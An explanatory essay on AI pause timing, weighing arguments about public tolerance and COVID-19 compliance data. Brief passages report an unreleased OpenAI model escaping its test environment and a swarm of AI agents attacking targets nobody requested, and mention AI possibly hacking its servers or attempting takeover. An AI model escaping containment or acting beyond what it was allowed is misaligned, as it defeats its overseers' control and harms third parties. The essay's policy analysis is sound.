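# Does pausing AI early use up the public support that a later pause would need?

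## What would it mean for tolerance of AI pauses to run out?

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to training or releasing more capable AI systems. A company can pause its own work, a government can order a pause by law, or several governments can agree to one. People usually want a pause because they fear that AI will improve faster than anyone learns to control it. Many people inside the industry share that fear. 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing AI development.

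Supporters of a pause disagree about when to have it. Some would wait, because they think voters and leaders will accept only so much restraint and an early pause would use up that willingness. Others expect a first pause to make the next one easier. Both predictions are about tolerance, meaning how far people will put up with a restriction and its drawbacks, whether or not they like it. Testing either prediction with evidence requires specifying the kind of pause, who would have to tolerate it, and what they would have to put up with.

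### What stops, and on whose orders

AI companies develop a new model in stages. They first train it by processing enormous amounts of data on many computers. The long initial phase of training is called pretraining. After training, staff use the model inside the company, sometimes to help build the next one. Releasing the model to customers is usually the last stage.

A pause can stop any of these stages. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed or limited work at each of them. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It had also limited its staff's use of one model and held back the general release of others, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

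Whom a pause affects depends on the stage at which it happens. When a company holds back a finished model, the customers waiting for it notice. When a company halts pretraining, the public loses nothing for months, because the model would not have reached them before then. Investors and employees may notice at once.

Who orders the pause matters even more. A company that pauses its own work needs no law or vote, and it can start again whenever it likes. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. But competitors keep going, and David Manheim objected in *What’s in a Pause?* that a lone halt gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. If tolerance ran out in this kind of pause, it would mainly be that of executives,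 shareholders and staff rather than voters.

A government can require every developer in its territory to pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence exists and has issued safety rules. For a pause imposed by law, the tolerance of voters matters, as does that of the legislators who would have to defend the pause to them.

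Between states, tolerance runs out when a government withdraws from the agreement. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit large-scale training, restrict research that makes AI more capable in other ways, and stay in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. How such a treaty would end is an open problem. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed a set of arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most have a procedure for a state that wants to leave early. For AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, so that a member can leave before an outsider could build a data centre big enough to catch up.

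Pauses also differ in what ends them. *Pause For Thought*, an overview of a 2023 debate, sorted the proposals partly on this basis. A "simple" pause lasts a fixed number of months. A "surgical" pause starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts no longer than the pausing side's lead over its nearest rival. A "regulatory" pause lasts until a regulator is operating, and a "total stop" has no end date. Worries about using up tolerance apply most to the surgical pause, because it needs people to be willing to pause on a particular date that nobody can know in advance.

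A pause is easily confused with a moratorium or with pacing. A moratorium is a formal halt to an activity, under a law or an agreement among those who carry it out. Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities advance without halting development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but also announces the company's own delay (Amodei, 2026). The two positions are compatible because the company stopped only one stage of its own work for some weeks, which did not halt the whole field. Finke similarly argues that a treaty capping the computing power used in training would slow AI development without pausing it, because even a low cap would leave developers free to improve their algorithms and data.

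CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. Counting those respondents as supporters of a pause would overstate public support for one.

### Five things that could run out

People who talk about tolerance running out may have any of five things in mind.

The most concrete form of tolerance is adherence, or how far people do what a rule or official advice asks. Adherence in an epidemic involves millions of people staying at home or wearing masks, while in an AI pause it mainly involves a small number of developers keeping their training runs switched off.

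Support is what people tell pollsters, and it can easily differ from adherence. A person can support a speed limit and still break it, or resent a tax and still pay it in full.

Trust in the people who made the rule also matters, and it is closely tied to legitimacy, the belief that an authority has the right to make a rule and made it fairly. Legitimacy gives people a reason to obey even when they disagree, so a government that has it can survive a period of unpopularity that would bring down a government without it.

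Legal power to pause AI is also separate from public tolerance. A parliament can let an emergency law lapse while most of the public still wants the rules, or keep powers on the books that the public would not tolerate a minister using. In the United States, much of the legal power to pause AI does not exist yet. Johnson notes that Amodei's suggestion that a federal centre should decide when a training pause is warranted would require new legislation.

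The last thing that could run out is a politician's willingness to attempt a pause. A politician who tries one risks political capital, which is the ability of a leader, agency or movement to push through burdensome measures. This ability may shrink or grow with use. Politicians' willingness doesn't always follow public opinion. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Trump continued to oppose a slowdown, citing competition with China.

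In Europe in the autumn of 2020, two of the five diverged. *Pandemic fatigue* (2020), a guide for governments from the World Health Organization's European office, reports that surveys kept finding that most people supported their government's COVID-19 strategy and wished to follow the advice. Yet governments were reporting that a growing number of people were not following the rules well enough. The polls and people's behaviour measured different things, so a minister could have correctly read the polls and concluded that the public's patience was holding, or correctly observed behaviour and concluded that it was giving out.

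### A stock, a muscle or a habit

Suppose a government orders a two-month AI pause, and public support for it falls from 70% at the start to 60% by the end. Later, the government orders a second pause, when the danger is about as great as before. What percentage of people support the second pause when it begins?

If tolerance is a stock that can't be refilled, like oil in the ground, support starts at about 60 and falls from there. Waiting a year doesn't restore it, and a longer or costlier first pause leaves less for the second. That would be a good reason to save the pause for when the danger is greatest.

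If tolerance for pauses works like a muscle, it tires with use and recovers with rest. Support for a second pause would start near 60 if the pause were ordered two weeks after the first, but near 70 if it were ordered a year later. Support would still fall during each pause, but an early pause would harm a later one only if the two were close together.

If tolerance of pauses works like a habit, it grows with practice. People who have lived through one pause know what it involves and may have found it less disruptive than they feared. Officials have worked out how to check compliance, and developers have learned how to shut down a training run in an orderly way. The second pause should therefore meet less resistance than the first. The fall from 70 to 60 in the example would be hard to explain on this view, since support should hold or rise once people have settled in. A long gap between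 pauses would weaken the habit, because people forget routines they never use. The draft agreement on superintelligence depends on something like this hope, since it starts with confidence-building and transparency measures and works up to restrictions for which, as its text acknowledges, the political will does not exist today.

The three pictures make different predictions about a second pause, if the danger is the same both times:

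| Picture | Tolerance at the start of the second pause | Effect of a longer first pause | Effect of a longer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Lower than at the start of the first | Lowers it further | None |
| Muscle | Lower after a short gap, about the same after a long one | Lowers it, unless the gap is long as well | Raises it |
| Habit | Higher than at the start of the first | Raises it | Lowers it, as practice fades |

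Support would fall during a single pause whether tolerance is a stock that gets used up or a muscle that tires and recovers, so a fall can't distinguish between them. Much of the evidence people quote about dwindling patience comes from one long stretch of restrictions and can't show whether patience would have come back. Testing that requires at least two rounds of restrictions with a gap between them, and preferably many pairs with gaps of different lengths.

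The five kinds of tolerance also need not all follow the same pattern. Adherence could recover between pauses while lost trust does not. A law that a parliament passes for the first pause may still be available for the second. An early pause could therefore make the next one easier to order but harder to enforce.

### Fatigue, rallies and getting used to things

The best-known example of tolerance running out is pandemic fatigue, which British officials called behavioural fatigue. WHO Europe defined it in September 2020 as "demotivation to follow recommended protective behaviours, emerging gradually over time". It suggested that people start a crisis by drawing on what psychologists call surge capacity, the mental and physical responses suited to short emergencies, and need a different way of coping when the emergency drags on. The threat also starts to feel smaller as it becomes familiar,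 while the losses from the restrictions add up. For some people, the harm from the rules comes to outweigh the danger the rules are meant to prevent. In a revised version that November, WHO Europe defined pandemic fatigue mainly as distress, which can lead to demotivation.

Researchers have not settled on one meaning of pandemic fatigue. *Expressions of pandemic fatigue on digital platforms* lists several, some of which equate fatigue with reduced compliance over time. Using fatigue to explain reduced compliance is then circular, because the reduced compliance is itself the evidence of fatigue. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* avoids this problem by treating fatigue as weariness with pandemic advice and with keeping up with the news, which researchers can measure by questionnaire and then compare with what people do.

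Pandemic fatigue, carefully defined, is a loss of motivation to follow protective measures over time *while the level of danger stays constant*. Someone who stops wearing a mask after infections have collapsed may not be tired of anything. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* recounts surveys in seven European countries and the United States, which found that fatigue rose with time and with the strictness of the rules, but also when the pandemic became less severe. Some of what looks like tolerance running out may therefore be people responding sensibly to lower danger.

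A rally effect, a short-lived rise in support for leaders at the start of a crisis, can mislead in the same direction. If a first pause begins during a rally and a second does not, the second will start with less support even if the first used up none, because the extra support would have faded anyway.

In the habit picture, people come to accept a restriction as ordinary after living with it, a process called normalisation. But people can also get used to a danger. WHO Europe warned of this when it said that "even the most outrageous circumstances become normal", and it expected complacency to follow, possibly while the real risk was rising. Time can therefore make a rule easier to bear but also make it seem less necessary.

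### Why COVID-19 is the natural test

The AI pauses so far have been short, and the companies imposed them on themselves. None resembles a series of public restrictions that a government imposed, lifted and imposed again, but the pandemic produced dozens of such series. England alone entered national lockdowns in March 2020, November 2020 and January 2021, and Chinese cities were still going through repeated lockdowns in 2022. These restrictions placed a heavy burden on nearly everyone, so if public tolerance does run out with use, the effect should be visible there. Governments also differed in how strict they were and how long they waited between rounds. The differences in waiting time could show whether tolerance recovers between restrictions or stays depleted.

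Researchers surveyed people throughout the pandemic. According to a BMJ blog post, 29 countries and areas in the WHO's European region used a common survey tool to follow people's perceptions, behaviour and wellbeing. The pandemic fatigue scale drew on repeated surveys in Denmark and Germany with a total of 34,582 respondents. But none of these researchers could hold the danger constant, because each new lockdown met a different wave of infection, and vaccines changed the risk again from the end of 2020. A raw comparison of one lockdown with the next therefore mixes the effect of repetition with the effect of a changing disease.

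## Why do some want to save a pause for later, and others to start now?

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Many people who had declined to sign it later signed a second letter, which ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman, who researches how advanced AI could change society, supported only the second letter. He explained why in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. People on both sides of the argument about timing still cite that interview.

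### Shulman's case for waiting

Shulman argues that a pause is most valuable once AI can automate AI research. Progress would then be far faster, and AI systems would be powerful enough to threaten a takeover or undermine nuclear deterrence. Developers would have to make those systems safe while the systems might be hacking the servers they run on, so having six months for that work instead of two could make an enormous difference. If AI research were running at ten times its old speed, a six-month pause would hold back five years' worth of progress at the old rate, compared with six months' worth for the same pause in 2023.

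The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people alive today should want AI that far surpasses human abilities, given that it might kill everyone but might also cure disease and ageing. The model assumes that safety work goes fastest just after such a system becomes possible, because researchers can then test the real system and use its abilities to help them. Progress slows again as they run out of easier problems. In the model, it is therefore often best to move quickly until the system is possible, then pause for months or a few years.

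Shulman also expects much more political momentum for a pause once there is clear evidence of what AI can do. Before then, a government would have to restrict a valuable industry based on a forecast.

Shulman's last claim is that pausing now, especially voluntarily, might mean "disproportionately giving up the opportunity to do pauses at that later stage". The whole case for waiting depends on this claim. If an early pause didn't reduce the chance of a later one, the world could do both, and the later pause's greater value would be no reason to skip the early one.

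Shulman's reasons for the claim are mostly about competition. Like David Manheim, Shulman expects a unilateral pause to help the least careful companies. If only the United States and its allies pause, influence over AI moves to the states that carry on. Shulman thought the 2023 letter would have made this worse, because it would have paused the training of large models but left everyone free to build chip factories and data centres. Competition would then be closer when AI became dangerous, and developers would be more tempted to cut corners.

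Public support came up only later in the conversation, when the host, Rob Wiblin, restated the argument as one about efficiency. He said that at any given level of public concern, campaigners should ask for the measures that add the most safety while annoying their opponents the least. A six-month halt, he argued, infuriates people who want AI's benefits quickly, and the gain in safety is unclear. Shulman agreed, and said a pause would come far down the list of things to spend political capital on, below intense work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and giving governments the ability to supervise AI companies.

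Wiblin's version is about what to prioritize at a given moment. A minister who spends this month promoting one bill can't spend it promoting another, but may have just as much influence next year. Neither this point nor the one about rivals implies that the public's willingness to pause can't recover once it is used, though people often cite Shulman for the idea that society gets only one chance to pause.

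Two of Shulman's claims are also in tension. If political will comes from clear evidence of danger, then much of the will for a late pause doesn't exist yet, and an early pause can't use it up. An early pause could still do harm if it made people distrust the evidence when it came, but that claim needs a separate argument.

Shulman was more favourable to a binding international agreement backed by all the great powers. He thought the best outcome might be a deal that regulates the pace of AI when it is advancing fastest. The next best would be a race between large blocs of countries in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety. The worst would be a close race between companies. Shulman also welcomed a US order that required companies to report on the training of powerful new models, because it hardly slowed AI and left a later pause possible.

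### How one pause could discredit the next

Bostrom lists fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Two of them might lead people to distrust later calls for a pause.

In one scenario, the pause comes too early, so people conclude that it was pointless and are less willing to pause again when it would help. In the other, campaigners call for a pause, but governments ignore them and nobody pauses. No catastrophe follows, and the people who raised the alarm lose credibility.

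The second problem can arise even if no restriction has ever taken effect. It is a version of the false-alarm effect, which researchers have studied in other kinds of warning. Campaigners can reduce the risk by tying their demands to what AI can do instead of predicting a disaster by a certain date. For example, they could say that developers should stop when their models can do most AI research unaided. Two years without a disaster wouldn't prove them wrong, as it would if they had said that AI would cause one within that time.

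It is harder to keep a pause from looking pointless afterwards, because a successful pause can look the same as an unnecessary one. If AI does no serious harm during a six-month halt, supporters can say that the halt worked, and opponents that there was never any danger. Supporters would have a better answer if the pause had produced something visible, such as a fix for a known fault in the models or a proven way to check that data centres are idle.

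Most of the other dangers on Bostrom's list have little to do with public patience. AI work might move to less scrupulous developers or to the military, or countries that had signed an agreement might cheat. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A late pause would face these problems too. Calls for an immediate pause might also bring only a partial one. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 post, raised this possibility even though it argued that models only modestly larger than those of the time could pose catastrophic risks and that nobody was prepared for them.

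The list includes Bostrom's fear that a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban, which contradicts the idea that patience runs out. The writer wolajacy (2026) shares this fear in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that AI's progress depends on heavy investment that would be hard to bring back once momentum was lost. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post from 2023, gives precedents for both outcomes. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which involves splicing together genes from different organisms, but other moratoriums became indefinite bans.

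The same public can't be both too impatient to accept a second pause and so content with the first that it never ends, but the two fears could apply to different kinds of pause. Bostrom expects a pause arranged by officials on practical grounds to be less likely to outlast its usefulness than one brought about by a mass movement against AI. He calls the dangers on the list "quite plausible" but gives no probabilities for them, so readers can't tell from the list which to worry about more.

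In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) says the risk of an endless pause is low, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. Grace also thinks that regulating AI too much would do tiny harm compared with regulating it too little.

### The case for starting now

In another 2026 post, Grace gave the name "pausing credit" to what people who favour waiting want to save. Grace observed that they talk as if there were a fixed amount of it, enough for a pause of perhaps a few months. Grace doubts this and gives several reasons to start early.

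Grace's first reason is that stopping AI development takes time, so a pause planned for the last moment before AI becomes too dangerous will come too late. That moment is also hard to recognise, because nobody can measure precisely how dangerous a new model is.

How long it would take to start a pause depends on who has to take part. Some of Grace's readers replied that the US government had recently moved quickly to restrict an Anthropic model. They thought the government could achieve most of a domestic pause by ordering the biggest companies to halt and working out the details later. An international pause would be much slower, because governments would have to agree on what to halt and how to check compliance, and negotiations often fail the first time. One reader expected any agreement to take effect two years after the talks.

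An international pause would take a long time to arrange, so anyone who wants one in 2029 should begin work now. But most of that work can go on while AI companies keep training models. Officials can draft treaties, and engineers can build tools for tracking chips. The long preparation time is a reason to pause early only if the arrangements need to be tested in a real pause, or if the danger may be too close to wait for the preparations to finish.

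Grace does expect a live trial to help. A first pause would build the machinery for later ones and show that pausing is possible, when a major obstacle today is the belief that it isn't. Carlsmith (2026), *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. The term fits Grace's view, since abilities usually improve with practice. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, it won't use the model for research into making future models more capable. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project welcomed the promise partly as practice. That practice is worth having, though people will learn little about policing a treaty from a short delay inside one company.

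Grace also argues that many people dislike AI but believe nothing can stop it, and that they would oppose it more actively if they saw institutions change its course. Some of Grace's colleagues consider public involvement risky because they think the public is unpredictable, but Grace thinks the danger is small.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects timing a pause at all. Elmore says campaigners have to start asking now to get a pause at any time, and expects the idea to become more popular as more people become familiar with it. In Elmore's view, a serious AI accident would increase support mainly among people who had already heard that a pause could prevent such accidents.

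Elmore's argument is a good answer to anyone who wants campaigners to keep quiet until the right moment. But it doesn't settle what happens to public support after a pause, because living with a pause differs from hearing about one. Someone can get used to the idea before it affects them, then turn against it when a promised medical tool arrives a year late. Bostrom worries about how people who have lived through a pause will react if it seems pointless in hindsight.

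Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made a more general case in 2022. Hubinger wrote that successfully using influence tends to produce more of it, though many people think of influence as a finite resource to save up. As evidence, Hubinger cited US presidents, whose victories in Congress tend to lead to more victories and higher approval. But a president with a large majority will win repeatedly anyway, so one victory need not cause the next. Even if it does, the finding covers only successful uses of power, so it doesn't show that a leader would gain influence from a pause that left voters wondering what it was for.

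Hubinger and Bostrom could therefore both be right. A first pause should make a second easier if people regard it as a success, and harder if they regard it as a mistake. Much of the disagreement about saving a pause is about how people would regard the first one.

Some of Grace's readers tested the argument against the example of COVID-19. One doubted that doing something once always makes it easier to do again, and wasn't sure that societies were as well prepared for a pandemic as in 2020. Another replied that people remember how to adapt to restrictions and would take the early stages of a new pandemic more seriously. This reader also thought that lockdowns had caused a backlash because they disrupted everyone's life, which a pause in AI research would not do. A third pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines, as a model that the next response could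 improve on.

The first reader gave a more careful version of the objection: a first attempt helps the next one if people think, then and later, that the measure was effective, fair and worth its drawbacks. By that standard, COVID-19 had probably improved scientific knowledge but worsened public attitudes. Both people in the exchange acknowledged that these were impressions, but they show how a society could become better at imposing a restriction while becoming less willing to accept one. Grace's point about machinery concerns the ability to impose a restriction, and fears about pausing credit concern the willingness to accept it.

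### A developer's lead really can run out

A pause can certainly use up a company's lead, whatever the public thinks of the pause. If a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for two months while the rival continues at the same speed, its lead shrinks to about four months.

Bostrom describes this as a frontrunner burning its lead, and finds it more attractive than most kinds of pause. It requires no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom adds that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months. A company that uses those months early won't have them when its models become more dangerous. *Pause For Thought* applied the same reasoning to countries, arguing that if America pauses and China doesn't, America ends the pause where it started, with China closer behind.

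Public tolerance for a pause is a separate matter from how the pause affects competition between developers. Voters may grow tired of a pause even if every developer stops together and none has to fall behind. If one company stops alone, its lead shrinks, but most voters lose nothing they would notice.

Arguments for waiting often shift between how long a company can pause before its rivals catch up and how long the public would support a pause. "We can only afford to pause for a few months" makes sense for a company whose rivals are a few months behind. It is much less convincing as a claim about how long the public would tolerate an international pause, since a company's lead has no bearing on that. One of Grace's readers made this objection to the whole idea of pausing credit, saying they knew of nobody who thought that an international pause was feasible but could last only a few months.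 In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman makes a similar shift within a few sentences, from society's "willingness to do a pause" to how rivals would gain from one.

People who argue for starting now can make the opposite mistake. Practice and familiarity may make people readier to accept another pause, but a company that stopped alone doesn't get back the months it lost.

A company could limit that loss by making its pause conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company announce that it has stopped trying to make its models more capable, and move the staff who did that work to alignment and products. If no other company follows, it starts training again, having lost only the time it took to find out. Many people would prefer companies to promise to stop if others do, but Irving doubts that such a promise would be any easier to get.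 A company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely like to do.

Irving was responding to the writer Scott Alexander, who had criticised a strategy known as SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes another option that Alexander wanted to keep open. The most careful companies would advance as fast as they could, reach dangerous AI well before anyone else, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin objects that this amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate the world's AI, since both plans require the supposed good side to go faster.

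Alexander regards the plan as a fallback. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a reply in which Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, followed by a pause among the companies most committed to alignment. Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* and wants people to stop building something that might kill everyone, but also notes that the practical differences are smaller than they appear. The fallback is a plan for saving a lead, so it would make just as much sense if the public would tolerate any number of pauses, provided that rivals refused to join them.

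### Whether "later" has already come

People who argued for waiting always accepted that the right time for a pause would come. By late 2026, some of those who had thought 2023 was too early were calling for AI development to slow down.

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from the models of 2026 about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. Amodei thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two working on alignment.

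Amodei's question is a useful test for any proposed pause, because a pause with no plan for the time is most likely to look pointless afterwards. But experiments on AI models are only one use of the time. Governments could have spent six months of 2023 drafting laws or opening negotiations, neither of which required a more capable model. The weakness of the 2023 models counts against a pause for technical research much more than against one for political preparation.

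Two developments changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. These developments are close to the conditions under which Shulman thought a pause would be most valuable and easiest to win. They don't fully match those conditions, since Amodei wrote in November that AI still couldn't build its successors entirely without people, though it might soon.

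Amodei's change of position is some evidence that political will grows as the danger becomes clearer. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable", and wrote that earlier, more modest measures had "felt like all that was possible". But Amodei runs an AI company and sees its models before the public does, so voters may respond later or differently. Amodei also came to support only pacing, partly for fear that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

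Others think this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop, and thinks Amodei's latest proposals would slow the car to about 85.

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States would use the pause to gain time and show China that it is serious, and would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

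The group doesn't want to save the American lead because it thinks the lead is too short. Lifland writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. If so, even using the lead at the perfect moment would leave most of the safety work undone. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The two positions differ mainly over how much time safety requires. If a year or two would be enough, there is reason to guard a lead of several months, but if it will take a decade, there is more reason to use those months to get an agreement.

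The AI Futures Project would thus use a one-sided pause, which Shulman warned against, to seek the kind of international deal he preferred. If China refused to negotiate, the United States would have given up part of its lead, and American leaders who wanted another pause later would have to persuade voters who had watched the first one end without a deal.

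## Did people stop following COVID rules as the months went by?

If people tire of a restriction, they should follow it a little less each month, even if the rule and the danger stay the same. In 2021 a team of researchers looked for that pattern in the pandemic's first year, before vaccines were widely available. They used 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and daily mobile phone location data from 124 countries. For each country, they compared behaviour in the first 30 days of compulsory measures with behaviour in later months. Governments kept changing how strict the rules were, so the researchers adjusted for that.

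People kept their distance less as time passed, but the decline slowed and then partly reversed. Mask-wearing rose. The researchers, like WHO Europe, had expected compliance to fall steadily.

### Distancing fell while mask-wearing rose

On the surveys' five-point scale, people's avoidance of gatherings was 0.68 points lower five to six months after the first compulsory measures than in the first month. Two months later it was only 0.54 points lower. The phone data also showed compliance falling and then partly recovering. Visits to shops and leisure venues rose by 19 percentage points more than the rules would predict, then fell to about 16 points above the starting level.

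Overall, reported distancing fell by about 15% between the first month and the lowest point, then recovered less than a fifth of that drop. Mask-wearing rose by almost one point, even after the researchers accounted for new mask mandates.

Distancing declined widely. Women and people over 60 were more careful than men and people under 30 at the start, but distancing declined in much the same way in all four groups. The decline was steepest in rich countries, where visits to shops and leisure venues rose by 21.5 points, compared with 14.7 in the poorest. People in the poorest countries had changed their habits less at first, so they had less distancing to give up.

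Distancing declined much less in countries where people generally trust strangers. The researchers' explanation is that staying away from others protects a community only if most people do it, so people find it worth the trouble only if they expect others to do it too.

Matthew Crane of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues found a similar split between distancing and masks in the United States. They surveyed 7,705 people every two weeks from April to November 2020, asking about 16 protective behaviours. The largest changes, as given in CIDRAP's *Fewer stayed home, more wore masks as pandemic wore on*, were these:

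| What people said they did | Early April 2020 | Late November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at home except for essentials or exercise | 79.6% | 41.1% |
| Had no close contact with people outside the household | 63.5% | 37.8% |
| Had no visitors | 80.3% | 57.6% |
| Avoided restaurants | 87.3% | 65.8% |
| Wore a face covering | 39.2% | 88.6% |

The researchers combined all 16 behaviours in an index from 0 to 100, which dropped from 70 in early April to the high 50s in June. It then stayed roughly level for five months and ended at 60. This timing casts doubt on Crane's statement to the medical news site Contagion, reported in *Drop in Adherence to Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Reflects Pandemic Fatigue*, that the results supported the idea of pandemic fatigue. If people had been getting steadily more tired of the precautions, the index should have kept falling.

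Rising infections that autumn could have made people more careful and hidden their fatigue, but the USC Schaeffer Center's *Change in Reported Adherence to Nonpharmaceutical Interventions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* adjusted for new cases in each person's state. It doesn't list an adjustment for the rules themselves. Most states were ordering people to stay at home in early April and had relaxed those orders by June, so many of the people who went out more were only doing what the law now allowed.

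### Most people who slipped came back

Average compliance can fall because everyone becomes slightly less careful or because a few people give up entirely. To find out which happened in the UK, *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines* (Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt, 2022) followed 50,851 adults from April 2020 to February 2021. At each survey, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were following the official recommendations. The study then grouped them statistically by how their ratings changed over time.

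People fell into four groups according to how their compliance changed over time. About a third reported high compliance throughout. Two other groups, together just over half of the sample, complied less during the summer and returned to roughly their earlier level in the second wave. Only the last group, about 15%, declined sharply and didn't fully recover, though its members still rated their compliance at about 5 out of 7 in February 2021.

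Most of these people returned to about where they started. This fits the idea that tolerance recovers like a muscle much better than the idea that it is a stock, because people who had used up some of a stock in the spring should have had less left for the winter. But deaths were higher in the second wave, so the greater danger may have offset some loss of patience. The volunteers had also chosen to keep answering surveys about COVID-19, so they were probably more careful than the average person.

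How long researchers followed people also affected what they found. Ramazan Ali, Lacourse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond what meets the eye*, surveyed 1,984 Canadians six times between April and July 2020. More than half belonged to a group whose distancing started high and then declined, and the same was true of staying at home. The surveys ended when many people in Britain were also following the rules less closely, so they would have missed any autumn recovery. This helps explain why the Canadian result looks much worse than the British one.

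### Other reasons to stop staying at home

Phone data can show people making more trips even if they haven't lost patience with the rules. A shop assistant who stayed at home in April because the shop was closed would make more trips after it reopened in June and they went back to work. Between spring and autumn 2020, the danger and the rules changed, and many people lost the option of staying at home.

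Two groups of British psychologists thought fatigue was the wrong explanation. Michie, West and Harvey, in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19* (2020), noted that the word can mean tiredness, a reduced ability to do something, or distress after a long ordeal. Any of these should produce a continuing decline in compliance, but they found no sign of one in British surveys. The share of people following every rule had fallen at first but had barely changed since July, and most people were still following most of the rules.

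Michie and colleagues also wanted to separate fatigue from other reasons for breaking rules. Someone may oppose a restriction because they will lose their job, or break a rule by accident because they misunderstand it. A government that blamed fatigue in either case would offer the wrong help.

Reicher and Drury (2021), in *Pandemic fatigue? How adherence to covid-19 regulations has been misrepresented*, argued that the public was following the rules far better than people believed. About 90% or more followed the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time. The news covered house parties but not people watching television at home, so rule-breaking looked more common than it was. Officials had repeatedly cited fatigue as a reason to delay or loosen restrictions.

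Self-isolation was the main exception. Only about 18% of people who were infected, or had been in contact with someone infected, isolated as they should have. But Michie and colleagues noted that the figure had been low throughout the pandemic, so fatigue can't have been the cause. Money and space explained more. In the first lockdown, the poorest people were three times less likely to self-isolate than the richest, though they were equally motivated. Reicher and Drury put adherence as high as 95% in New York, where the city offered people money, food, hotel rooms and pet care.

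This account convincingly explains why some people never followed a rule, but it explains less well why people who had managed to follow one later stopped. Wright and colleagues found that crowded housing had little to do with which group a person fell into. People who liked taking risks, felt less empathy or were young were much more likely to be among the 15% whose compliance declined.

The British surveys that reassured the critics may also have been too general to detect the problem. Because the recommendations changed between April and August, a person could truthfully report following them in both months while seeing far more people in August. A person could also keep most of the rules while giving up the hardest one.

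### What remains after allowing for danger and money

The international team could answer some of these objections, because it had already allowed for changes in the rules. The researchers then allowed for danger too, using the trend in deaths, the number of Google searches for COVID and the temperature. This reduced the fall in reported distancing from 15% to 12%, and the fall in the phone data from about 45% to about 35% of the original change in behaviour. Changes in danger therefore accounted for some of the decline, but most of it remained.

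The same adjustments cut the later recovery in reported distancing from 18% of the lost ground to 5%. People seem to have become more careful again that autumn mainly because the virus was spreading, and much less because an easier summer had restored their patience. That weakens the case for the muscle picture, at least for distancing.

Money doesn't explain the decline well either. Distancing didn't fall fastest in poor countries or among the unemployed, as we would expect if people had stopped because they couldn't afford to continue. Poorer countries did see some decline. *Adherence to COVID-19 preventive measures in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that in online surveys of 26,678 people in six African countries, the average score for following five precautions fell from 3.80 to 3.57 between spring and summer 2020.

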